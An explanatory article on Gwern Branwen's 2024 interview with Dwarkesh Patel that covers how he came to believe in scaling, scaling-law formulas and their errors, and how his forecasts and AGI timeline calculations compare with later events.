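# Gwern Branwen's 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel on AI scaling, AGI timelines and writing for AI

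## The interview, its speaker and how he came to believe in scaling

Gwern Branwen is the pseudonym of an American writer who publishes long, often revised essays on his website, Gwern.net. He writes about statistics, drugs, literature and many other subjects, but people who work on artificial intelligence know him mainly for arguing in 2020, just after OpenAI released its paper on the language model GPT-3, that neural networks would keep improving as engineers made them larger and that most commentators had failed to see this. In November 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had already interviewed several people involved in scaling up AI, published a long conversation with him. About a third of it covers why larger AI models are more capable, when machines might match people across most intellectual work, and what is worth writing before they do. Most of the rest is about Gwern's own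 life.

Gwern dropped out of computer science because the Java courses bored him, and he credits Wikipedia, which he began editing as a schoolboy, with teaching him how to write. He came to believe in scaling by following other people's papers for years, so it makes sense to check his claims about them against the papers themselves.

### How the interview was made

Gwern Branwen gives the fullest account of how the interview was made in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, the copy of the transcript on his own site. His one condition was that Patel publish no recording of him. His reasons were mostly privacy and past attacks on him and his family, but he has also been hard of hearing since birth and doubts that he sounds as good as he writes. The two talked in person for several hours in August 2024, while Gwern was visiting the San Francisco Bay Area. They then edited the conversation into a transcript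 of more than 15,000 words, moving some questions, cutting padding and adding links.

Patel wanted a video anyway. After several failed attempts with voice actors, voice synthesis and computer graphics, he re-enacted the conversation with a friend, Chris Painter, who spoke Gwern's answers, and then replaced Painter on screen with an avatar. The voice in the episode is therefore Painter's, not a disguised version of Gwern's. A fair number of listeners still complained that the "AI voice" sounded robotic, and Painter responded with a T-shirt saying he was not Gwern. Because the pauses and emphases are part of a performance, the transcript is the better source to quote.

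The episode came out on 13 November 2024 as *Gwern Branwen - How an Anonymous Researcher Predicted AI's Trajectory*. Patel has since retitled his page *Gwern* and added "Anonymous writer who predicted AI trajectory on $12K/year salary". Gwern had no salary. He mentions receiving 900 to 1,000 dollars a month from supporters, topped up from savings, and Patel calculated the yearly figure from the monthly amount.

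There are two versions of the transcript. Patel's is close to what he published in 2024, while Gwern's includes later remarks in square brackets, some of which update the argument. When they recorded the interview in August 2024, Gwern complained that nobody wanted to train models by trial and reward to work through a problem at length before answering. In September, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which it had trained this way. The complaint was already becoming outdated when the interview came out, and according to a bracketed note in Gwern's copy, the laboratories have since started training models this way in earnest.

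Gwern reports that the episode did very well and that everyone who mentioned it to him was positive about it, though they were a friendly sample. When someone reposted clips on Twitter in mid-2026, most of the comments were extremely negative. The appeal for donations at the end of the episode raised a six-figure sum over the following years. From May 2025, Gwern spent much more time in the Bay Area.

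### The vocabulary

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, which start out random and change during training. A language model is a network that predicts text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. For example, after "She filled the kettle to make some", a half-trained model might give "tea" a probability of 60 percent, "coffee" 30 percent, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The model's *loss* on that token is −ln 0.6, or about 0.5, if the real text continues with "tea", and −ln 0.3, or about 1.2, if it continues with "coffee". A lower loss means a better prediction. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have made the real continuation more probable.

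*Pretraining*, the first and largest stage in making a language model, repeats this exercise over an enormous collection of text, the *training corpus*. Developers usually follow it with *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model acts, receives a reward or penalty for the result, and changes to earn more reward. *Compute* is the total amount of calculation that training or running a model takes. The interview uses *shoggoth*, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, as a nickname for the alien-seeming language model behind a friendly chatbot.

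A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss from its compute, data or parameters. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a compact one:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

Here $C$ is compute, $b$ is a negative number, and $c$ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, since text is never fully predictable. If $b$ were −0.05, ten times the compute would cut the removable part of the loss by about 11 percent, and each further cut of that size would take another tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the fit accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss.

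The *scaling hypothesis* is the bolder claim that simple neural networks become generally intelligent given enough compute, data and parameters, without a new algorithmic insight for each ability. Scaling laws describe loss, so someone could accept every published one and still doubt that falling loss leads to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Definitions differ, and neither speaker offers one.

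### From doubt to GPT-3

Gwern was skeptical of scaling at first. In the mid-2000s he read the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who argued that work on AI would be nearly futile until computers had the processing power of a brain, and that once they did, researchers would discover the right network design. He found this ludicrous because he thought algorithms were difficult mathematics, and that buying a lot of computers would not produce the right one.

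Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, took the argument more seriously and kept updating the extrapolation on his blog. Gwern remembers the posts predicting a first generalist system around 2019, somewhat human-like agents around 2025 and AGI by 2030. Legg's own forecast for AGI was a probability distribution that peaked in 2025 and had a mean of 2028. Having dates made it possible to check the idea against events.

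The image-recognition networks DanNet and AlexNet appeared in 2011 and 2012, trained on graphics processors (GPUs), chips designed for video games. Gwern was impressed but unsure whether they were an isolated success or the start of what Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg had predicted. As he kept reading, datasets and models grew, researchers went from one consumer GPU to two and eventually to eight, and every day somebody applied the same kind of network to another problem. He insists that he changed his mind slowly, without a moment of revelation, as he saw more and more cases that fit the three forecasters' view of the world better than his own.

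His next landmark is GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, though he seems to have mixed it up with an earlier OpenAI model. He recalls being amazed by GPT-1's "unsupervised sentiment neuron", and adds that you just build the Transformer (the network design behind the GPT models) and the intelligence comes. The sentiment neuron was found in the earlier model, a recurrent network, which reads text in order and carries a running summary forward. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) describe it in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained it on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, and found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. That unit alone sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3 percent accuracy, compared with 92.9 percent for all 4,096 together. When they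 fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the model wrote reviews to match.

The slip does little damage to Gwern's story, because the paper does support the lesson he took from it, that a model trained only to predict text can learn an abstract concept it wasn't trained to recognize. If anything, the lesson came a year earlier than he says. But it was narrower than it may sound, and someone could reasonably have read the paper in 2017 without coming to believe in scaling. Radford and colleagues deliberately chose a corpus that resembled their test. On business reviews, which were less like the training text, accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as they gave the classifier ten thousand times as many labelled examples.

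GPT-2, in 2019, shook Gwern more, because it could summarize a text when prompted, without any training aimed at summarizing. He treats GPT-3, the following year, as the crucial test. It was similar in design to GPT-2 but more than a hundred times larger, so comparing the two came fairly close to isolating the effect of scale. If scaling were bogus, he says, the GPT-3 paper should have been unimpressive. Within the first couple of pages, he found a chart of few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a handful of examples in the prompt. It showed that larger models gained more from the examples. People on Twitter were pointing out that GPT-3 did not even beat the best specialized systems, but Gwern was looking at how its scores improved with model size. He was angry enough to write up the argument in his 2020 essay "The Scaling Hypothesis".

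Branwen was recalling all this four years later, after events had supported his view, and such accounts tend to be tidier than the experience was. The test still looks fair.

### Why others missed it

Patel asks what the many people writing about AI in 2020 were getting wrong. Gwern first answers that they did not know the relevant results, and the one he rates highest is a paper from the Chinese company Baidu, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger slices of data, using about fifty years' worth of GPU time. In all four areas error fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent usually between −0.07 and −0.35. Halving the error therefore takes about seven times as much data at the steep end of that range and about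 20,000 times as much at the shallow end. Better network designs reduced the error but did not appear to change the exponent. This was close to the strongest support for Gwern's outlook available in 2017.

Gwern summarizes the paper as showing that scaling laws "just keep going and going forever, practically". But Hestness and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually, at a level of error that no model can get below because some examples are ambiguous or mislabelled. "Forever" therefore overstates their claim, though "practically" is defensible because they had not yet reached that level in any real application.

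Gwern's second example is BigGAN, a 2018 image generator. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes pictures while another tries to tell them from real ones. GANs are notorious for breaking down in training. Gwern says people still insist that they cannot scale past millions of images, even though BigGAN managed 300 million "without a sweat". He is right about BigGAN. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) reports that training on 292 million images stayed stable over many hundreds of thousands of steps, while runs on the much smaller ImageNet collection tended to collapse.

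The moral he draws is shakier. If every architecture works given enough GPUs, he asks, how important can algorithms be? The same experiment gives an answer of sorts. Brock and colleagues scored their pictures by a statistical distance from real ones, on which real photographs in that collection get 1.9 and lower is better. A plain model with 317 million parameters scored 48.4. With the paper's design changes, a model of 99 million parameters scored 23.5, and doubling the width of that network brought the figure down to 13.8. On this measure, then, better design did at least as much as size. (On a second measure of quality, most of the gain came from the extra width.)

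A third example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go, chess and shogi. Gwern says it came about partly because DeepMind was tuning hyperparameters, the settings that training does not learn by itself, and noticed that the program improved as the team removed more and more of its tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar account of an earlier program, AlphaGo, but there the team removed a different component. AlphaGo judged positions by combining a neural network's estimate with "roll-outs", which played the game out to its end quickly and roughly. Automatic tuning kept shifting weight from the roll-outs to the network, and the team finally dropped the roll-outs but kept the tree search. This tuning is linked to AlphaZero indirectly. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on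 reinforcement learning and games, records that DeepMind tuned the intermediate program, AlphaGo Zero, in the same way and that AlphaZero reused its settings.

Gwern's larger point, that only a laboratory with a lot of compute could have learned this, holds up well. Before adopting the cleverer method, Chen and colleagues needed 400 GPUs for almost seven hours to test one value of one setting. The values they eventually found were very different from those chosen by hand, and sometimes could not have been found by adjusting one or two settings at a time.

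His other explanation is about how scientists write. He says that papers do not report truthfully where ideas come from. They present a finished line of reasoning and leave out the failed runs. A researcher who knows that her own result came from luck and persistence therefore assumes that she is the exception and that other laboratories work by deep thought. If everyone believes this, the whole field overrates insight and underrates compute, which makes the failed runs possible. A small change in settings can decide whether a network learns anything, so someone who can make only three attempts will probably conclude that a good idea is bad.

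His phrase for this, "systematic falsification", is too strong. Hestness and colleagues write openly that research often involves large-scale searches over settings "with some serendipity", and Radford and colleagues mention the many designs they tried first. But the AlphaGo case does fit the pattern, since the short paper explaining what the team had learned from tuning appeared in December 2018, more than a year after the AlphaGo Zero paper that made the new design famous.

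Gwern's example of an idea that came too early is the residual network, or ResNet, which he says researchers published in 1988 and the field forgot until 2015. In a ResNet, each block of layers adds its input, unchanged, to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, used this to train networks of up to 152 layers and won that year's main image-recognition contest. In the 1988 work, Kevin Lang and Michael Witbrock trained a small network to tell apart the points of two interlocking spirals. Their network had connections that skip layers, but according to the Wikipedia article *Residual neural network*, each layer fed all the later ones, which makes it more a forerunner of DenseNet, a 2016 design, than of ResNet.

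Skip connections existed in 1988, though not in the form ResNets use. Gwern is confident that the old version would have worked with enough compute. He may be right, but success on the two-spirals problem is weak evidence about networks of 152 layers, and by his own account, small architectural choices, such as the form of the connection, can make a huge difference to the result.

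## The scaling argument and how Gwern's predictions turned out

In his 2020 essay on GPT-3, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern tries to explain why a program that only predicts text should become intelligent. His explanation depends on the order in which a network learns things.

### Why prediction might require reasoning

Gwern measures a model's loss in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. An untrained model has a loss of 8 bits. Learning that "e" is common, "z" is rare and a space comes about every five characters lowers the loss to about 5. Learning spelling and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words appear together (nautical terms in sea stories, for instance) lowers it to a little under 3. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. Gwern offers these numbers only as illustrations, based on watching small networks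 train.

After that, progress is slow because the remaining mistakes are rare. Gwern imagines a sentence about Janelle, who eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random adds one bit to the loss, or about 0.014 bits per character over a sentence of seventy-odd characters. Any reader would notice the mistake, but fixing it barely lowers the loss. A character who is alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later adds even less. People reach about 0.7 bits per character, by the estimate he uses. He argues that "the last bits are deepest," meaning that the gap between a good model and that figure contains most of what we call thinking, from cause and effect to working out who at a dinner party is scheming against whom.

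Small gains can matter a lot when they accumulate. *Paper on The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), on the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, summarizes work by Akshit Sinha and colleagues, who argue that returns to scale may diminish on single steps but not on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 percent, it has the same chance of finishing 693. This example concerns long tasks, not text loss, but it shows how a tiny average improvement can be worth having.

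To explain why a network would learn to reason instead of just memorizing, Gwern suggests that a large network contains a vast number of small sub-models, each a different way of predicting some of the data. The ones that memorize examples or rely on superficial cues learn fastest, so a small network with little data stops there ("neural nets are lazy"). With enough data, memorizing takes more space than a general method. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method for addition would take up, but it can't store every sum on the internet. Eventually the simplest sub-model that predicts the sums is one that adds. Gwern thinks the same pressure, applied to many slightly different tasks, produces a sub-model that can learn a new task from the prompt, as GPT-3 did.

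He presents this as a guess assembled from several lines of research, and theorists still haven't settled the matter. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes the reason for the power law as unclear. The closest thing to a derivation of Gwern's picture is in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026). Suppose that a model needs about $n^{2\beta}$ tokens of training data to detect relationships between words $n$ tokens apart, and that the avoidable loss left after using $n$ tokens of context shrinks as $n^{-\gamma}$. With $P$ tokens of data the model can then use a context of about $P^{1/(2\beta)}$, so its avoidable loss falls as

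$$P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

Both exponents come from measuring the text itself, and small GPT-2-style models trained on Wikipedia articles followed the predicted curve. Models learn short-range patterns first and need more data to learn long-range ones, much as Gwern described.

But a smooth loss curve is weak evidence that a model is progressing from spelling to reasoning. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), small transformers learned to predict random walks on a random network of 8,000 points. Their loss followed a power law even though the data contained none.

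Gwern also had doubts. He writes that the argument had always felt to him like a magic trick, because it shows that a model with low enough loss must be intelligent but not that anyone could reach that loss. There might not be enough text, or the network might use all its capacity on trivia. He was persuaded by GPT-3 rather than by the logic of the argument.

### Search over Turing machines

Four years later, when Patel asked him for a grand theory of intelligence, Branwen answered that intelligence is "search over Turing machines". A Turing machine is a simple theoretical model of a computer. Every computer program has an equivalent Turing machine, so the phrase amounts to "search over programs". On this view, a brain or network finds and stores a huge number of special-purpose solutions rather than one master algorithm, and scaling means searching through more and longer programs.

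Patel objected that his clever friends seem to have more general horsepower, not a longer list of tricks. Gwern replied that the horsepower is compute, which lets them search more programs for longer. In a note he added later, he compares this with graphics processors. A new one trains far smarter networks than an old one because it does more multiplications per second, not because it contains a secret algorithm. He also points out that there is no "IQ gland" whose loss removes only reasoning, and that engineers can usually take a large network and extract a small one that does a single task equally well.

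Gwern's reply concedes more to Patel than it seems to. If some people have more compute for every kind of problem, they do have general horsepower, and the two men disagree mainly about what to call it. The search also needs something to conduct it. In a neural network that is the training procedure, which is the same for poetry and arithmetic and looks a good deal like a master algorithm. Gwern's own essay also describes the generic, learned-to-learn sub-models as the most impressive product of scale, which is hard to reconcile with a theory of endless special cases. Since a Turing machine can describe any computation, it is hard to say what observation would count against the theory.

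Gwern infers that if intelligence is a slow, resource-intensive search, evolution should usually encode the solution directly in an animal's genes instead, which might explain why human-level intelligence is so rare.

### The formula and a mistake about units

The numerical part of the essay is a formula fitted to the GPT-3 models:

$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

$C$ is training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at a thousand trillion per second. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. For a thousand times as much compute, it gives 1.24.

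Gwern writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss of about 3.3. This seems to be a mistake about units. He takes the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity, which was about 10, meaning the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. That gives 3.32 bits, but the scaling formulas use natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) states this explicitly, and its formula gives 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10, for a model of GPT-2's size. The loss therefore fell from 2.30 to 1.73, or by about a quarter.

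Even that is approximate, because the two figures come from different collections of text. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), allows a fairer comparison because it gives results for both models on the same two tests. On a set of old newspaper articles, perplexity fell from 35.8 to 20.5, a 16 percent drop in loss. On LAMBADA, which requires using a whole passage to predict its last word, perplexity fell from 8.63 to 3.00, and the loss did halve. The larger gain on the test of long-range understanding fits Gwern's account, though two tests don't prove much.

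The error weakens his argument less than one might expect. He reasons that if halving the loss brought so many new abilities, cutting it by about another 30 percent should bring more. On the corrected figures, GPT-3's abilities came with a cut of only about 25 percent, so the next thousandfold increase in compute would bring a slightly larger percentage cut than the one that had just impressed him.

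A more serious weakness is that the formula lacks a constant like the $c$ in OpenAI's GPT-4 formula, so it predicts a loss of zero with enough compute. As *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts, later researchers added a constant, and with it a thousandfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less. We also can't check the 1.24 directly against a newer model's loss, because loss figures depend on how developers split text into tokens.

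Critics often describe such curves as diminishing returns. The day after the interview came out, Gwern commented under Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* (2024) that these returns were well known and that researchers had already measured them. In *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* he proposes keeping the term for results worse than the known power laws predict. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, also treats predictability and diminishing returns as compatible. There was at least one early sign of diminishing returns in Gwern's stricter sense. DeepMind reported in *Scaling Language Models* (2021) that its models followed a straight line up to 7.1 billion parameters, but that the largest, Gopher, fell noticeably short of it on many datasets. DeepMind suggested that Gopher might have had too little training, and its later work on Chinchilla, a smaller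 model trained on more text, supported that explanation.

### What anyone had predicted

Patel's episode title credits Gwern with predicting AI's trajectory, but Gwern wrote the essay after GPT-3 and admits in it that the model surprised him. He had expected something closer to 100 billion parameters than 175 billion, and he thought other companies' large models showed that the gains from scaling were starting to shrink. He did predict that models with trillions of parameters would be possible and useful, at a time when many researchers thought the expense absurd.

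In the essay he also asks whether anybody had forecast GPT-3's results quantitatively, and answers "Not that I know of." But four months before GPT-3, Kaplan and colleagues had published a formula that predicts loss from compute. For GPT-3's compute it gives 1.76, close to the 1.73 from the later fit. Gwern knew their paper and credits OpenAI with the forecast, so he must have meant abilities, and a footnote to the essay supports that reading. He had a point, because you can't tell from a loss of 1.73 that a model will write working JavaScript. In *A postmortem of my predictions about GPT-3 from 21 March 2019*, a forum user scores their own forecast, which got the year and the rough amount of text right but wrongly expected training on pictures and a secret release.

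Gwern was wrong about how companies would react to GPT-3. He thought an arms race was unlikely because Google and DeepMind had the money and hardware but not the conviction. Later in the same piece, he asked whether people might soon be discussing giant models trained on text, video and robotics, with planning and reinforcement learning added. In 2025 he answered in a note, "Roughly, yes."

The blogger nostalgebraist made the most thoughtful contrary forecast in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), which was written in July and published in November, when nostalgebraist no longer endorsed all of it. Nostalgebraist accepted that loss would keep falling and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of human abilities, but disagreed about how fast models would gain them. If the abilities people care about emerge only with the last small reductions in loss, reaching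 them might take far more compute than anyone could buy. Nostalgebraist predicted that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal", automating routine language work without becoming smart in any way that GPT-2 was not.

Much of nostalgebraist's case rested on how people tested models. Nostalgebraist noted that on most tasks GPT-3, working from examples in its prompt, did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. The examples might only identify the task the user wants, without teaching GPT-3 anything. These were good criticisms of the evidence in 2021, and the BERT comparison also fits Gwern's view that small models can do most single tasks. But the forecast was badly wrong about abstract reasoning, of which nostalgebraist expected that "little will come". The models that later excelled at it, though, were trained with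 extensive reinforcement learning as well as being bigger.

### The predictions of May 2022

Gwern made a broader set of forecasts in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a post for GPT-3's second anniversary. They covered the next two years, and he later added verdicts on some of them in brackets. The last column below is based on what had happened by late 2026, which gives slow developments more time than his two-year window.

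| Forecast | Gwern's own verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Video generation is the next thing to fall | None | Right: OpenAI showed its Sora model in February 2024 |
| Somebody will get around to generating music | Right: Suno and Udio did, and got sued | Right |
| Google's PaLM will remain the largest dense model | None | Probably right, but leading labs rarely publish sizes now |
| Automated theorem proving may be near a sudden jump | None | Right, with the biggest results in 2026 |
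| Large companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access | "the most important wrong prediction" | Wrong |
| The largest vision models will resist adversarial examples | Not yet proven, and researchers moved on | Unsettled |
| A successor to Gato should handle robots, code, chat and games | Unknown: Google dropped the research | No Gato 2; general agents grew out of language models |
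| No major progress in self-driving cars | None | Doubtful by 2024, wrong since |
| China is probably overrated | None | Mixed: strong in open models, behind at the frontier |

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while many newer models use only a fraction of them. Adversarial examples are images altered slightly to fool a network. Gato was a single DeepMind network that played games, captioned pictures and controlled a robot arm.

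Gwern was usually right about what the technology could do and much less reliable about what organizations would do with it. He thought the big companies were too timid to scale up their models in 2020 and too timid to release them in 2022. ChatGPT proved him wrong within months. He says he doesn't feel bad about this mistake because nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw how popular a slightly better model with a convenient web page would be. That seems a fair defense of getting the date wrong, but a weaker defense of his general assumption that companies are timid. He made a similar assumption about self-driving companies, which he called too risk-averse to put large models on the road, but by spring 2025 Alphabet was reporting more than 250,000 paid Waymo rides a week.

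Gwern's guess about mathematics turned out best, though he made it tentatively ("Perhaps math?") in a paragraph about surprises. He reasoned that models were getting good at code, could work through a problem in writing before answering, and could combine this with search and more compute. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, then withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859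 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the following day.

### Agents, reinforcement learning and creativity

When Patel asked why models that could write good code still couldn't do a software engineer's whole job, Branwen said nobody was training them to. He thought the models of 2024 had acquired agency by accident, by learning from text that people wrote while pursuing goals. Training them properly, he said, would mean recording what an agent saw, what it did and what reward followed.

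Gwern doesn't see the laboratories' later turn to RL as a defeat for pretraining. He writes in his bracketed note that RL still depends on a powerful pretrained model because it is "one of the most expensive possible ways to learn anything". In pretraining, a model gets a correction at every token. In RL, a model that writes ten thousand tokens of reasoning and then learns only whether its answer was right gets at most one bit of information, and if it never produces a right answer, it has nothing to imitate.

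Evidence from 2025 mostly supports him, with one important disagreement. RL can add a great deal. When the Chinese company DeepSeek applied it directly to a pretrained model, rewarding correct answers, the model's score on a hard school mathematics competition rose from about 16 percent to above 70. Yang Yue and colleagues then asked whether such training creates abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given hundreds, which suggests that they already had the abilities needed. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied with much longer training on more varied tasks, after which their model solved some problems that the original never solved, however often it tried. The amount of RL therefore seems to matter, and it takes a lot of compute. A chart from OpenAI that appears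 in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* shows o1's accuracy on the same competition rising by roughly equal amounts each time the compute for training, or for answering, is multiplied by the same factor.

Gwern was less sure about creativity. He said the biggest unresolved tension in his worldview was the relationship between human and machine intelligence, and wondered why GPT-4 could memorize so much without being creative while people remember so little and still seem smart. Some days he argues that language models learn from fewer examples than people do, and other days he argues the opposite. It was reasonable to describe GPT-4 as uncreative, but that description no longer fits the best models. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate solutions to hard optimization problems. Scott Aaronson reported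 in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the proof's central construction completely new.

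## When Gwern expected AGI and how to plan for it

Gwern told Patel that between 2005 and 2010 he would have put AGI "somewhere well past like 2050". He thought he might live to see it but didn't count on it. After the image networks of 2011 and 2012, his estimate came down by about two years every year until the interview.

### Two years per year

Those figures roughly agree with the date he gives a few minutes later. Twelve years passed between AlexNet in 2012 and the interview in 2024, so at two years per year the estimate moves 24 years earlier. That gives 2026 when starting from 2050, or 2028 when starting from 2052, which is still a modest reading of "well past".

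Each year, Gwern's expected date for AGI moved two years earlier, so the time remaining shrank by three years. It fell from 38 years in 2012 to two in 2024 and would have reached zero within another year, so the trend could not have lasted much longer. Such a steady drift also suggests that Gwern was revising too slowly, because a forecaster who can predict that next year's estimate will be two years earlier should move this year's estimate now.

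Gwern thought people got carried away by AlphaGo. Reinforcement learning stalled after OpenAI's project to play the video game Dota 2, failing on hard problems outside simulated games. He recalled wondering at that point whether he had expected too much as well, until the GPT models ended that doubt.

### Where 2028 came from

Gwern mentioned a date for AGI in passing, after Patel asked whether Gwern really expected an AI to write a Gwern-quality essay within two or three years. Gwern said that "the Anthropic timeline of 2028" seemed a good starting point for personal planning.

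That is a date to act on rather than a forecast, since Gwern doesn't say how likely AGI is by then. Somebody who thought AGI by 2028 was only 25 percent likely might still plan around it if planning took little effort, much as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. The heading for this part on Patel's transcript page, *Gwern*, is "What to do in remaining 3 years until AGI". Gwern had talked about "3 years" himself, but the heading makes him sound surer than he was.

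It isn't clear which Anthropic statement he had in mind. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told Patel that within two or three years a model might pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. In April 2024 Amodei guessed in an interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times, which a blog reposted as *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, that models would reach ASL-4, one of Anthropic's safety levels, "anywhere from 2025 to 2028". ASL-4 covers models that could greatly strengthen a hostile state's military, or that come close to copying themselves and surviving without help. Amodei placed it perhaps one step short of models that raise "truly existential questions", so 2028 was the latest year in his range for something less than AGI. That June, Fortune (2024) quoted Avital Balwit, Anthropic's chief of staff, who thought the next three years might be her last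 working, which points to 2027.

Gwern may have credited Anthropic with a date he had known for years. The 2028 date is more clearly linked to Shane Legg, whose blog Gwern was reading long before Anthropic existed. According to Lifeboat's *Google AI Chief Says There's a 50% Chance We'll Hit AGI*, Legg announced at the end of 2011 that there were even odds of AGI by 2028, and he was still giving those odds when Patel interviewed him. Gwern also recalls in his 2020 essay that when he first became interested in AI, in 2004, "dates like 2028 seemed impossibly far away".

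Anthropic's own forecasts moved earlier after the interview and then later again. In October 2024, The Decoder reported, Amodei wrote that extremely capable AI could appear as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025 the company told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", defined as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, tries to make this forecast testable in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* It would count the forecast as wrong if by July 2027 AI obviously can't do nearly all of AI research and development without human help, or comparable work in other fields. Anthropic had not stated a probability, but Redwood's author put the chance that the forecast comes true at about 6 percent.

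In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer". That means mid-2027 to mid-2028, which is near the date Gwern attributed to Anthropic. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as hoping for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Two months later ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

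### The calculation of 2020

Gwern had once worked out dates from numbers, in a footnote to *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He wanted to know how much compute a GPT-style model would need to predict text as well as a person does. There was little human data to compare with. On LAMBADA, the test of predicting a passage's last word, GPT-3 had a perplexity of 3.0, and an OpenAI blog post had put people at 1 to 2 without giving a source. From scraps like these he guessed that GPT-3 made about twice a person's error. Matching people would then mean cutting its loss from 1.73 to about 0.86. With the formula from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, and $x$ for the multiple of GPT-3's compute, that gives

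$$2.57 \times (3640x)^{-0.048} = 0.86$$

and $x$ comes to about 2.2 million.

He then estimated in two ways when anyone could afford to train it. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, as OpenAI had found for previous years, 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute was about 22 doublings away, which meant 2027. The second estimate started from GPT-3's training cost of about $5 million, which implied that the larger model would have cost something like $10 trillion in 2020. If the cost of a given level of performance halved every 16 months, that would fall to about $1 billion in 2038. Gwern called the extrapolation irresponsible and added that the 2027 date was itself a good reason to think the compute trend would soon end.

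The trend did break. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. Total capacity differs from the size of the largest single training run, but at that pace the 2.2-million-fold increase would take about twelve years, until 2032. Epoch estimated that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 1,600 times as many as GPT-3. If the largest runs have kept growing four- or fivefold a year since then, they now use somewhat more than 10,000 times as many operations as GPT-3, and Gwern's figure is still roughly 150 to 200 times higher.

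The 2038 date, by contrast, is probably too late. Gwern took the 16-month halving time from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown and said it included progress in both hardware and algorithms. But Hernandez and Brown measured only the fall in the number of operations needed, which comes from better algorithms. Cheaper hardware lowers the cost further. If the price of an operation also halves every two years, the combined cost halves in just under ten months, and the billion-dollar model arrives around the end of 2030.

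A bigger problem is the guess that GPT-3 made twice a person's error. The human data are also consistent with one and a half or two and a half times, and because the exponent in the formula is so small, a slight change in that ratio enormously changes the compute needed for parity. At one and a half times, parity needs only about 4,700 times GPT-3's compute, which the largest runs have probably passed. At two and a half times, it needs nearly 200 million times.

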